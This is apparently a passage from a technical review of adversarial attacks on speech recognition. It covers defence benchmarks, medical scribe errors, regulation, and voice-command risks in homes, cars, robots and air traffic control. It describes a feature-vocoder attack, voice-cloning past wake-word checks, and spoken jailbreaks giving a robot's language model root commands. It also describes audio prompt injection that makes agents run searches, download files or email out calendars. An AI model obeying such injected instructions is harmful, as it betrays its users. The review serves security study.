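|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Whisper small | 4.8% → 5.7–5.9% | none |
| Low-pass filter | Whisper small | 4.8% → 6.5% | very little |
| MP3 compression | DeepSpeech 2 | 8% → 9% | little |
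| WaveGuard's transformation | Whisper small | 4.8% → 6.8% | up to 0.8 s per clip and a second transcription |
| AudioPure | Whisper small | 4.8% → 6.2% | 0.9 s for a one-second clip |
| Smoothing with 16 votes | DeepSpeech 2 | 9.7% → 9–12% | 15 more transcriptions and a vote |
| PVP, random format | Whisper | 2.0% → 2.0% | none |

WaveGuard reduces accuracy only if the system uses the transcript of the transformed audio. A system that uses WaveGuard purely as a detector keeps its normal transcripts but sometimes flags harmless audio as an attack. PVP needs three transcriptions for detection, which took 0.08 seconds per recording in Pizarro and colleagues' test. Noise flooding, an older detector that keeps adding noise until the transcript changes, took 7.36 seconds.

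Prescott and colleagues show the clean WER of their codecs only in graphs, but their tables give a rough upper limit on how much a codec raises it. With the codec Mimi in front of wav2vec 2.0, WER was 5.2% under a weak attack, compared with 3.9% for clean speech without a codec, so the codec itself probably adds about one percentage point at most in that setting. They don't report Mimi's running time.

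### The feature-vocoder attack

Most of these defences assume that the attacker adds a small sound to the recording. Liao and colleagues' attack of June 2026 adds nothing and instead regenerates the speech from altered features:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = V\big(E(x) + \delta\big), \qquad \frac{\|\delta\|}{\|E(x)\|} \le 0.1$$

Here $E$ is WavLM, the network that extracts the features, and $V$ is the vocoder. The search takes 50 steps, or about ten seconds per utterance on one graphics processor.

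This attack could plausibly get past the defences. Adversarial training on added noise teaches a recogniser to ignore small changes to individual samples, but the attack changes all of them. A purifier makes audio more like natural speech, but a vocoder's output already resembles natural speech, so the purifier may have little to remove.

Liao and colleagues computed every attack on the undefended Whisper small, then tested defended versions on the same files. The table gives WER on LibriSpeech. The adversarial training results are for the first of four variants, which all performed similarly.

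| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 15.5% | 8.4% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 30.3% | 42.0% | 55.4% | 42.4% |
| Muting Whisper | 99.5% | 6.1% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Feature-vocoder | 75.4% | 71.3% | 68.4% | 57.0% | 70.9% |

None of these attacks was adaptive, so the low figures for PGD and the muting sound don't show that the defences would hold against an attacker who knew about them. The high figures for the feature-vocoder attack are much stronger evidence that the defences can fail, because that attack succeeded without any knowledge of the defence, and an adaptive version could do at least as well.

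WaveGuard is a detector, but its column gives error rates, so Liao and colleagues must have used its transformation to try to recover the words. They don't report how often it would have flagged the recordings. The drop in error rate from 75% to 57% suggests that the transformation changed many of the transcripts. WaveGuard flags recordings whose transcripts change this way, so it might have caught a good share of these attacks. VMI-FGSM's error rate in the same column is almost as high as the new attack's.

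Another defence, labelled "PVP Vote", hardly affected VMI-FGSM or the feature-vocoder attack, which both stayed above 78%. The name suggests precision-varying prediction, but Liao and colleagues don't describe the method or cite Pizarro and colleagues' paper.

There is also something wrong with part of the data. The paper repeats the comparison on Chinese speech, and seven of the nine VMI-FGSM figures there equal the English ones multiplied by 1.032, to within rounding. Separate measurements on two languages are very unlikely to produce that. The paper also reports, implausibly, that AudioPure gives a character error rate of 27.7% on clean Chinese speech but only 6.0% on the same speech with the muting sound in front. The English comparison with PGD and the muting sound doesn't depend on these figures, but the claimed lead of 36 points over the best earlier attack depends on VMI-FGSM.

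The adversarial files made on Whisper small also transferred to recognisers that the attack had never used. Word error rate (WER) was 53% on Whisper large, 40% on HuBERT and 42% on wav2vec 2.0. With defences in place, WER stayed above 30% on HuBERT, and a low-pass filter raised it from 42% to 48% on wav2vec 2.0. On Whisper tiny, WER was 65% after one kind of adversarial training.

This is a marked change from 2020, when Abdullah and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks almost never transferred, though they tested targeted attacks and this one is untargeted. The attack may have succeeded on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 partly because WavLM, like them, is a self-supervised model and probably represents speech in a similar way.

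The attack also worked when the audio was played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a smartphone. Liao and colleagues tested 100 utterances by three speakers and got a WER of 78%, compared with 7.5% for clean speech played the same way. They call the test preliminary because it covered few devices and conditions.

If resynthesis garbled the words, a different transcript would not be a recognition error. When Liao and colleagues ran the process without the part of the search that attacks the recogniser, WER was 6.6%, about two percentage points higher than for the original recordings. Resynthesis alone therefore explains very little of the attack's effect on the undefended model. They don't report a test with random feature changes of the same size, which would show how much of the remaining effect depends on the search.

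The best evidence that people can still understand the attacked clips is the ten listeners' word error rate of 5.5%. The listeners also judged 86% of pairs of clean and attacked clips to be indistinguishable and noticed no significant distortion in 92% of the attacked clips played on their own. Software that predicts listeners' ratings gave the attacked speech 2.95 and the originals 3.07.

These tests lack controls, such as having listeners rate pairs of identical clips. In Qin and colleagues' study, people judged only 85% of identical pairs to be identical, so 86% is about as high as could be expected, although the two groups answered slightly different questions. It is also unclear from the paper whether the listeners who wrote down the words had already heard the clean versions. If they had, the 5.5% figure makes the attacked speech look clearer than it was.

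Even so, these problems are too small to explain the gap between 5.5% for people and about 70% for a defended recogniser. The result is strong evidence against any claim that a recogniser trained on added noise, or placed behind AudioPure, is robust in general. It doesn't rule out adversarial training, because none of the defended models had trained on resynthesised speech. Liao and colleagues suggest developing defences that account for feature changes, but they didn't test one.

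The attack spoils transcripts but doesn't let the attacker choose the new text. It also replaces the whole recording, so the attacker needs the finished speech in advance. It therefore suits someone who wants an uploaded video to evade moderation, but not someone who wants to disrupt a live conversation or make a voice assistant open a door.

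## Speech recognition in medicine

Doctors have dictated notes to speech recognition software for decades. The software transcribes the dictation, and the doctor or a transcriptionist corrects the text.

Newer tools, known as ambient scribes or ambient voice technology, capture the conversation during a consultation, transcribe it and generate documents from the transcript, as HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* explains. (HSSIB investigates patient safety in England's health service.) Many are cascaded systems, in which a language model selects what goes into the note. The clinician is supposed to check the draft before it enters the patient's record.

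In a third use, an automated system talks to the patient without a clinician. Ufonia's Dora holds routine telephone consultations with patients after cataract surgery. A language model conducts the call, so a wrong word in the transcript can change the next question as well as the record.

### Frequent errors and significant errors

A clinically significant error is one that could change a patient's diagnosis, treatment or safety if nobody corrects it. The most frequent errors, such as a missing "um" or "the", are usually harmless, but a missing "not" in a statement about aspirin is clinically significant.

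Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, tested how well WER tracks clinical impact. They used commercial recognisers from Google and Deepgram to transcribe 21 real Dora calls and 21 mock general practice consultations. Two clinicians then compared 298 of the patients' utterances with the recognisers' transcripts. For each utterance, they judged whether the transcript alone would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition and, if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant. The clinicians agreed on 79% of the utterances (kappa = 0.54), and most disagreements were between no impact and minimal impact. They then met and settled on a single label for each utterance.

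In one mock consultation, the doctor asks a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient answers "Not throat", but the transcript has "not so". The WER for that utterance is only 12%, but the clinicians rated the error significant because the transcript no longer rules out a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction. Another patient, asked about nausea, says "been feeling fine actually", which is transcribed as "it's sitting fine actually". The WER for that utterance is 33%, but the error has no clinical impact.

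Ellis and colleagues compared each measure with clinical impact using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.21 for WER and 0.23 for character error rate. The best of the 28 measures, a small model that detects whether two sentences imply each other, reached 0.42. WER was on average about 15 percentage points higher for utterances with significant errors than for those with harmless ones, so it does provide some information about risk.

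The choice of utterances probably made WER look like a less useful metric than it would in everyday use. Ellis and colleagues left out everything the recognisers had transcribed perfectly and added utterances with a WER of 40% or more, which brought the average to about 50%. A WER of zero reliably indicates that an utterance is safe, but the sample contains no such cases. The study therefore shows that once a recogniser has made an error, WER is a poor indicator of how much the error matters.

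They also built an automated judge from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model. A program revised the model's instructions using 218 of the labelled examples and used 30 more to choose between versions. On the remaining 50, the judge matched the clinicians' agreed label 90% of the time (confidence interval 82% to 96%). The clinicians' first answers matched that label 94% and 80% of the time, although those answers had helped to determine it.

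The judge was tested on only fifty examples, and only some of them involve significant errors. The reported scores imply that it correctly labelled 11 significant errors and made four mistakes involving that category, either misses or false alarms. That is too few to estimate how often it would miss a dangerous error. The judge also needs a correct transcript to compare with, so it can help a developer test a recogniser but can't check a live call. Six of the ten authors work for Ufonia, which has an interest in a cheap and accepted safety test.

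### Twelve more wrong words

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, studied how transcription errors affect the finished note. They used 272 simulated consultations with actors as patients, like those in medical school examinations. They mixed noise into each recording, transcribed it with Whisper large-v3, and had a language model turn the transcript into a structured note. They kept the language model's settings fixed, so any difference between two notes on the same consultation came from the transcript.

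Another language model, GPT-5.2, scored each note from 1 to 5 against a list of facts that physicians had checked. A note counted as unsafe if it scored 1 or 2, for example because it omitted a warning sign or gave a wrong number.

| Added sound | SNR | WER | Unsafe notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.5% | 13.6% |
| Room and traffic noise | 15 dB | 17.3% | 27.2% |
| Room and traffic noise | 10 dB | 18.0% | 25.7% |
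| Room and traffic noise | 5 dB | 20.6% | 40.4% |
| Other people's speech | 5 dB | 54.7% | 91.5% |

The quietest room noise raised WER by 0.71 percentage points and doubled the number of unsafe notes from 37 to 74. Some of the errors would be easy to miss on a quick reading. One changed how far a patient could climb before getting breathless from "3 or 4 flights of stairs" to "three or four steps", and another changed the duration of a patient's pain from two hours to two days.

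The 0.71-point rise in WER that Jiang and colleagues call negligible amounts to roughly 12 more errors per consultation, assuming about 150 words a minute and the recordings' average length of 11 or 12 minutes. Any of these errors could affect a number or a "not". The noise probably changed more words than that, because it can remove some errors while adding others, and the rise in WER reflects only the net change. This would help explain why they also found about 273 new factual errors in the notes for every 100 additional word errors.

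No clinician scored the notes, so the true share of unsafe ones could be higher or lower than GPT-5.2's figure. The doubling is better evidence than either percentage because the same judge scored both conditions. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether harmless changes to a transcript may also lead a language model to write a different note. However, such random variation should correct about as many notes as it makes unsafe, so it is unlikely to account for the doubling.

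The study also tested a remedy that required the language model to attach a word-for-word quotation from the transcript to each safety-relevant entry. The system deleted any entry whose quotation wasn't in the transcript. At 5 dB, unsafe notes fell from 40% to 33% with room noise and from 92% to 71% with competing speech. The check removes claims that the language model invented but not false statements that the recogniser put into the transcript, which limits its value against an attack on the recogniser.

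### Words that nobody said

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) is the best-known study of hallucination in speech recognition. In the study, Whisper transcribed thousands of short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained a whole phrase or sentence that nobody had spoken. Of these hallucinations, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or made up facts about a person. Hallucinations were more likely in recordings with long pauses, which puts people who speak haltingly at greater risk.

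The 2023 tests did not use medical consultations, but hospitals were already using the same recogniser, Whisper. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians used a Whisper-based scribe from the company Nabla, and that it deleted the original recordings, with the company citing data safety. Without the recording, nobody can establish whether the patient said a sentence or the software made it up.

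More recent work has found that AI scribes can invent content both when transcribing speech and when writing notes. In one of Jiang and colleagues' noisy recordings, a patient describes an aching ankle, and Whisper adds a question about blood in the stool and the statement "I take Metformin" (a diabetes drug). The language model that writes the note can also invent content when the transcript is correct. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025), clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of about 13,000 sentences in machine-written notes and rated 44% of the hallucinations as major.

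A note can also be wrong even when every sentence in it has some basis in the conversation. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes an example from a study by Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one test scenario, the clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint but then decided on a wrist brace, and one scribe's note recorded the splint as applied. This error could have occurred even if the recogniser had a WER of zero.

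### What survives review

The clearest figures on errors in signed notes come from dictation, before ambient scribes were common. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents*, Zhou and colleagues (2018) checked 217 notes from two American health organisations against the recordings. The recogniser's drafts had 7.4 errors per 100 words. Professional transcriptionists reduced this to 0.4, and the notes that doctors signed had 0.3, but 42% of signed notes still contained at least one error.

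Only 6.4% of the errors left in the signed notes were clinically significant, or about one significant error per 5,000 words. Review therefore worked well, but transcriptionists did most of it. Ambient scribes are normally used without a transcriptionist, and the doctor has to check a summary instead of words they chose themselves.

Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found that AI scribes had mistranscribed drug names and diagnoses in patient records, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the United States, *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed clinicians' comments on the notes. One concern was how scribes transcribed long discussions of major procedures, including the risks and benefits of surgery. These comments show that clinicians catch some errors, but not how many they miss.

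Official reports give little idea of the total. Patient Safety Learning, citing the *Health Service Journal*, says the British medicines regulator received five reports about these tools in 12 months, fewer than experts had expected. HSSIB opened an investigation in August 2026. According to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026), it had found signs that the routes for reporting AI-related incidents were too immature to give confidence that anyone was spotting new risks.

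An error that the first reader misses can spread. Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety* that clinicians copy text from signed notes and that other AI tools summarise and code it. They argue that evaluations should follow errors through the record instead of stopping at the first draft.

### Attacks tested on medical recognisers

All the errors described so far in medicine were accidental. There appears to be no published experiment in which anyone attacked a medical recogniser or altered recordings of consultations to cause errors.

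In *DeepAdversaryDefense*, the paper closest to this topic, Panwar, Singh and Singh propose a secure recogniser for medical speech. They give the example of an attacker who changes a patient's "I need urgent medical help" into a message that all is well. But they trained the recogniser on TIMIT, a general collection of sentences read aloud, and tested it only against the fast gradient sign method, a weak attack. The paper also refers several times to identifying "the driver's voice", so the design may originally have been meant for cars.

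The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022) gives a similar example of a patient whose call for help is reversed, again with no experiment to support it. The review *Securing AI-based Healthcare Systems using Blockchain Technology* (2022) found very few studies on protecting against adversarial audio.

Researchers have attacked medical AI more directly, using text rather than sound. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes experiments on 1,200 patient notes in which researchers altered language models' instructions or training to try to make the models advise against vaccination, prescribe more ibuprofen or order needless scans. The security company HiddenLayer reports in *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) that it found a way to plant hidden instructions in a widely used scribe.

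Some medical recognisers are general recognisers such as Whisper, which many published attacks defeat, so the lack of experiments is not evidence that these systems are safe. Nobody has measured how well those attacks work on two people talking across a desk, with medical vocabulary and whatever processing a commercial scribe applies.

### From an attack to a harmed patient

The argument that adversarial audio endangers patients holds only if an attacker can reach the audio and has a reason to attack, the attack causes an error that matters, and the person who reviews the note misses that error.

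The audio of a consultation is fairly hard for an outsider to access, because the room is private, the speech is live, and the attacker usually doesn't know which recogniser is in use. However, a patient or companion can bring a phone, and sound from one device can affect another. The attack by Liao and colleagues worked through a loudspeaker and a smartphone, but it needs the finished recording. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports a test closer to clinical conditions, in which noise from a nearby laptop degraded the transcription of someone speaking into an iPhone more than random background noise did.

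Such attacks may not survive ordinary processing. In the same study, noise reduction stopped every attack that an iPhone had recorded through the air, while 70% of the original files still worked. Scribes may well apply noise reduction, and few outsiders would know enough about it to design an adaptive attack. An attacker who tampers with the model doesn't need to play audio in the room. For example, a supplier might build its scribe on a downloaded recogniser with a backdoor that adds or removes "not" for a particular speaker.

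*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson et al., 2019) argues that people have financial reasons to manipulate healthcare software, since records determine what insurers pay. Someone might also want to alter a note to support a compensation claim, obtain a controlled drug or harm a particular patient.

The usual objection is that attackers have easier methods than adversarial audio, and for most attackers this objection is strong. A patient who wants a false symptom in the record can simply claim to have it. A dishonest clinician can type it. An outsider can steal a password, or hide instructions in a document that the AI scribe reads, which may affect many patients at once. I know of no reported use of adversarial audio against a health service. The objection applies less to someone who wants the error to look like an accident.

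Accidental errors already show that a single wrong word can make a medical note unsafe, but it is harder for an attacker to produce a chosen error on demand. The attacks that need the least knowledge of the speech or the recogniser mostly garble or empty the transcript, which a doctor would notice. Changing "two hours" to "two days" while leaving everything else intact requires a targeted attack, which is much harder on live speech and an unknown model. Liu and colleagues' opening sounds, which add a chosen phrase to an otherwise correct transcript, are an exception, but they have to be built for particular models.

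In the noise test, ordinary room noise doubled the number of unsafe notes. This suggests that someone could make a clinic's records less reliable simply by leaving a fan running near the microphone, though they couldn't choose the errors. The sound wouldn't seem suspicious, and a defence that looks for adversarial perturbations wouldn't detect it.

Review by the clinician is the main safeguard against all these errors, because someone who was in the room can recognise a wrong drug whatever caused it. Elsayed (2026), in *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems*, reviews evidence that this safeguard weakens as notes improve, because clinicians under time pressure read less carefully when the drafts usually look good enough. Digital Health's *We can fix the hidden flaws in ambient voice technology* (2026) similarly argues that security faults in scribes can cause errors too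 subtle for anyone to notice.

Careful review removed about 96% of the errors in dictation. The quality of review depends on how a clinic organises it. Elsayed recommends that clinicians check at least the medication list, the diagnoses, the plan and the important negatives before signing. These checks would help with an ambient scribe, but much less with an automated call, because the clinician reading the transcript never heard the patient.

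There is much stronger evidence that serious transcription errors occur and get past reviewers, even without an attacker, than that someone could reach the audio and would choose to attack it with adversarial perturbations, which remains mostly conjecture. Health services therefore have more reason to adopt measures that work against both accidents and attacks, such as keeping recordings long enough to check a disputed sentence, than a detector built only for adversarial perturbations.

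### What regulators require

**United Kingdom.** In July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explained in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* that whether a scribe counts as a medical device depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose. A product that only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a device. A product is a device if it suggests diagnoses, or if it saves its notes and orders tests without review. Two products with identical functions can be classified differently if one manufacturer advertises that its product "guides diagnosis".

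An ordinary scribe thus stays outside device regulation partly because clinicians review its notes, although there is limited evidence on how well they do so. None of the 27 scribes that Stanciuc reports in use had medical device status. An earlier NHS England procurement notice, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, had required suppliers to register their product in the lowest class of medical device.

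Other duties apply whatever a product's status. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells hospitals and practices to write a safety case and hazard log, assess data protection, and audit the notes once the product is in use. Users must approve any output before any further action. NHS England's letter to hospital leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), makes boards responsible for checking that these arrangements exist, including training and clear routes for reporting incidents.

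None of these documents sets a test for adversarial audio. The MHRA names hallucination as a known hazard that manufacturers should reduce by design. In its guidance, NHS England warns of hidden instructions to language models, but mentions adversarial attacks only to refer readers to a general explanation elsewhere. The government has also published a code of practice on AI cyber security, as Digital Health notes, but the code is voluntary.

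In the United States, tools that only draft notes generally don't go through device review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a gap that the security company Flare points out in *AI Enables Both Efficiency and a New Attack Surface in US Healthcare*. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed much administrative and record-keeping software from the legal definition of a device. The security rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, still requires hospitals and their suppliers to assess risks to patient data and protect it from improper alteration, but it has no provisions specific to speech recognition.

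The FDA has more specific expectations for software that counts as a medical device. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists "model evasion", meaning inputs crafted to deceive a model, among the threats manufacturers should consider. That description covers adversarial audio, though the guidance doesn't single out sound.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to an explicit rule on adversarial attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their use. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained models and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples. The wording fits both a perturbation played in a consulting room and a backdoor in a downloaded recogniser. *The AI Act in a law enforcement context*, which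 examines software for transcribing police interviews, discusses attacks on Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 under this requirement.

These duties don't yet apply. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as triage of emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety certification (*National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date applies to medical devices that need an outside assessor. A scribe that only writes up conversations may not be high-risk, and Article 15 would then not require its manufacturer to test it against adversarial audio.

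## Voice commands to devices, vehicles and software agents

A voice command goes straight to software that acts on the transcript, whereas a doctor can read a dictated note before signing it. If a command to lock the door is transcribed wrongly, the error may go unnoticed until someone finds the door open. It therefore makes more sense to count wrong actions than wrong words when evaluating commands.

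### Two ways to get a command wrong

A false acceptance occurs when a device performs an action that no authorized person ordered. A false rejection occurs when it fails to carry out a genuine order. A device that unlocks the door when its owner says "lock" makes both errors.

Suppose a household gives 1,000 commands with an average of five words each, and the recogniser gets 50 of the 5,000 words wrong, a WER of 1%. Forty of the errors are in words like "the" and do not affect what the device does. Nine make a command unintelligible, so the device asks the speaker to repeat it. The last one changes "lock the front door" to "unlock the front door" as the family leaves for a holiday. Eliminating that error would reduce the WER only to 0.98%.

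False acceptances also come from speech that isn't meant for the device. A television that is on for four hours a day produces about 3,600 sentences daily. If an assistant wrongly acts on one in 100,000 of them, it does something nobody asked for about once a month. Its WER on those sentences is irrelevant, because it can transcribe them perfectly and still be wrong to act on them.

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of agents that take in sound, write the decision to act as a policy $P$:

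$$\hat a = P(\hat s,\, \hat d,\, u,\, c), \qquad a^* = P(s^*,\, d^*,\, u,\, c)$$

Here $\hat s$ is the system's guess at who spoke, $\hat d$ its guess at whom they were addressing, $u$ the requested operation and $c$ the context. Stars mark the true values. Security fails when $\hat a = 1$ (the system acts) but $a^* = 0$ (it shouldn't have). This covers a stranger mistaken for the owner and a television mistaken for someone talking to the device. It doesn't cover "lock" misheard as "unlock", because $u$ is the same on both sides. Including that error would require a separate symbol, $\hat u$, for the system's guess at the operation.

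An attacker needs only one false acceptance. If each attempt works with probability $p$, independently of the others, at least one of $n$ attempts works with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. With a 5% chance per attempt, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts works is 64%.

Palacios-Castrillo, Palacios and colleagues found in *Analysis of the security and privacy of smart personal assistants* that an assistant almost always gave the same answer when they repeated a command in the same voice. Replaying a failed recording is therefore unlikely to work, so the attacker has to vary the sound or try it on many devices. A popular video makes it easy to reach many devices. If a million homes played a sound that works on one device in 10,000, it would succeed in 100 of them.

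### Home assistants and locks

Speech to a home assistant can open a lock, turn off the heating, place an order or start a phone call. Assistants can also activate by accident. Li and colleagues mention that Siri activated several times when people nearby said "Are you serious?"

In a June 2026 paper, Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues tested an Apple HomePod Mini, an Amazon Echo Show and a Google Home Mini in an ordinary living room. Before they had registered any voice, the Amazon device let them buy something without a check on the owner's phone, and the Google device gave out personal details of the owner's contacts.

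They then registered an owner's voice and split each command between two people. All three devices checked the voice only on the wake phrase, such as "Alexa", so anyone could finish the command once the owner had said that phrase. An attacker's sound therefore doesn't need to imitate the owner if it can follow a wake phrase the owner spoke.

An attacker can also clone the wake phrase. The researchers used four voice-cloning tools and gave two of them only 13 or 14 seconds of the owner's speech. Alexa accepted clones from all four tools, Google Home from three, and the HomePod from one. The HomePod did not respond to ordinary recordings of its owner, but accepted them when the researchers sped them up slightly.

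The study tested real products in a real room, but the room was quiet and the loudspeaker was no more than a metre away. It is good evidence that voice is a weak form of authentication, but gives less evidence of how often a burglar would succeed through a window. Unauthorised purchases are also less useful to an attacker than they seem, because Amazon delivers to the owner's registered address and the owner can return the goods. A lock is a more valuable target, but the burglar still has to be there in person to enter.

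### Cars

The clearest case of physical damage from a spoken command in everyday use was accidental. In February 2026, the driver of a Lynk & Co Z20, a Chinese electric car, asked it to turn off the reading light. The headlights also went off, attempts to turn them back on failed, and the car hit a motorway guardrail, according to Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026). Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* reports that the company confirmed a voice command had switched off a moving car's headlights on the night of 25 February.

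It is less clear which component failed. Internet Info Agency (2026) says the system mistook "turn off all reading lights" for "turn off all vehicle lights", and blames speech recognition, the interpretation of the words and the control logic. If the recogniser misheard the command, the error would be one wrong word in five in English. But it may have transcribed every word correctly and a later stage picked the wrong lights, in which case its WER was zero.

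Either way, the company's remedy works, because its software update lets drivers turn off a moving car's headlights only by hand. Owners who tested other brands found signs of similar faults, according to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*, so other companies had probably omitted this limit too.

A new Chinese standard will require physical controls for 19 functions in new models from July 2027. The Next Web's *A rethink for China’s carmakers as regulators tell them to fix quality* (2026) lists gear selection, wipers, hazard lights and the switch for driver assistance among them. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported on the draft ten days before the crash, so the standard wasn't a response to it. Physical controls give the driver another way to act when voice control fails, but a voice command can still do the wrong thing unless the software blocks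 it.

Deliberate attacks on cars are much less well documented. The 2017 ultrasound experiments reached an Audi's voice system from 10 cm away.

### Robots and operating theatres

Unitree's G1, a humanoid robot, uses an OpenAI language model to turn spoken orders into actions. At a security conference in Hamburg in December 2025, three researchers who had examined the robot showed that carefully chosen sentences could make this model run system commands with full administrator rights, according to heise online's *39C3*. An attacker could then watch through the robot's camera. The researchers say Unitree has sold over 50,000 G1s.

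An attacker can hijack a robot with ordinary audible speech, even if the recogniser transcribes every word correctly, when the robot's language model has been given administrator rights. At a hacking contest in Shanghai, researchers took over robots by voice or radio, and those robots then attacked others, according to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*.

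In Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, a Unitree humanoid under a researcher's control rushes at the reporter, swinging its fist. The demonstration is better evidence of the harm a hijacked robot could do than of the danger of voice commands, because speech is one of several ways to take control. The same researchers can also take over these robots by radio, and the G1's radio link had no encryption.

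Li and colleagues' survey of embodied AI describes how errors in perception grow as they pass into reasoning, planning and movement. A robot may act on a wrongly transcribed word without anyone having a chance to catch it.

Surgeons have given spoken orders to equipment since the 1990s, when the AESOP robot arm held and moved the camera during keyhole surgery. A false acceptance moves an instrument inside a patient, and a false rejection leaves the surgeon without a view when one is needed. Neither error is clearly safer, whereas with a voice-controlled front door, doing nothing is usually harmless. The argument that someone might attack surgical equipment through sound rests on analogy with other robots, and an outsider would have difficulty playing a sound in an operating theatre.

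### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers instruct pilots by radio. Speech recognisers built for this work process the conversation and update the controller's screen, for example by highlighting the aircraft or filling in its new altitude. The controller may later rely on a wrong entry, although the entry doesn't itself turn the aircraft.

Researchers in this field have gone further than most in replacing WER. Helmke, Shetty and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Speech Recognition And Understanding Performance in Air Traffic Control Domain*, treat each complete instruction (aircraft, type of command and value) as one big word and then align the two lists in the usual way. With $N$ correct instructions,

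$$\text{recognition} = \frac{\text{matches}}{N}, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{S + I}{N}, \qquad \text{rejection} = \frac{D}{N}$$

The error rate counts wrong instructions on the screen, and the rejection rate counts missing ones. In one example, the system gets two of four entries correct, changes "left" to "right", adds a route that nobody gave and misses a speed. The recognition rate is therefore 50%, the error rate 50% and the rejection rate 25%. They add up to more than 100% because of the added route.

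The measure ignores differences in wording that would greatly increase the WER. Helmke and colleagues give 19-word and nine-word versions of one message, both containing the same three instructions. *ATCCaps* (2026), a collection of controllers' speech, is also meant to preserve the details that determine whether an instruction is safe.

Even with a low WER, a system can misrecognize many commands. CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, reports a WER under 5% and a command recognition rate of just over 85% for one project. If word errors were independent, a command that depends on three words would be recognized correctly $0.95^3 \approx 86\%$ of the time. Real instructions depend on more words, since an aircraft's callsign alone has several, so the software must use context to correct some errors. Helmke and colleagues' program, for example, uses the flight plan to complete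 a partly spoken callsign. On more than 12,000 commands from Prague, it reached a recognition rate above 96% with a WER of over 2.5%.

Designers can also accept more missed recognitions in exchange for fewer wrong ones. Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment*, describe two prototypes. One was designed to produce almost no wrong callsigns, even if it recognised only 50% to 85% of all callsigns. The other was designed to recognise over 97%, with fewer than 1% wrong. When software filled in a command, the controller could accept, correct or reject it. After two simulations, the researchers concluded that the technology didn't add to the risk with these precautions, but it was not yet in use.

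There appears to be no published attack on an air traffic controller's speech recogniser. An attacker with a suitable radio could speak to pilots directly, which would be easier and more dangerous than attacking the recogniser.

### Agents that take audio directly

A software agent can send email, spend money and change files. In a cascaded system, the agent acts on a transcript, and the backdoor that added a bank transfer to one person's speech showed how readily an agent may carry out an inserted instruction. Newer agents use a model that takes audio directly, so there may be no transcript to inspect or use to calculate WER.

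These models receive instructions and material to work on through the same input. If a user uploads a meeting recording for the model to summarize, and someone has altered the recording, the model may treat a hidden sound in it as an instruction. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents such an attack, AudioHijack, and tests it on 13 open models.

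The attacker can't know what the user will ask. AudioHijack therefore searches for a change to a 15-second clip that makes the model produce the attacker's text for 100 different requests, much as a universal perturbation works on many recordings. The search also tries to make the model pay more attention to the clip and less to the user's words. The attacker's text can be a tool call, a short piece of code that a model outputs to make other software do something.

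The attack hides the change by shaping it like an echo. It starts from the measured echo of a real room and adjusts it during the search. Chen and colleagues report an SNR above 28 dB, but they measure it against a version of the clip that already has an echo, so the figure leaves out the echo itself. People may notice the echo but have no reason to distrust it.

Three of the models could use tools. The table gives the share of trials in which the model correctly carried out the attacker's action. All trials used requests that were not part of the search.

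| Attacker's action | Ultravox | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a chosen web search | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Download a file | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Read the calendar, then email it out | 95% | 83% | 59% |

Voxtral did better in the last row because it often asked the user before sending the email.

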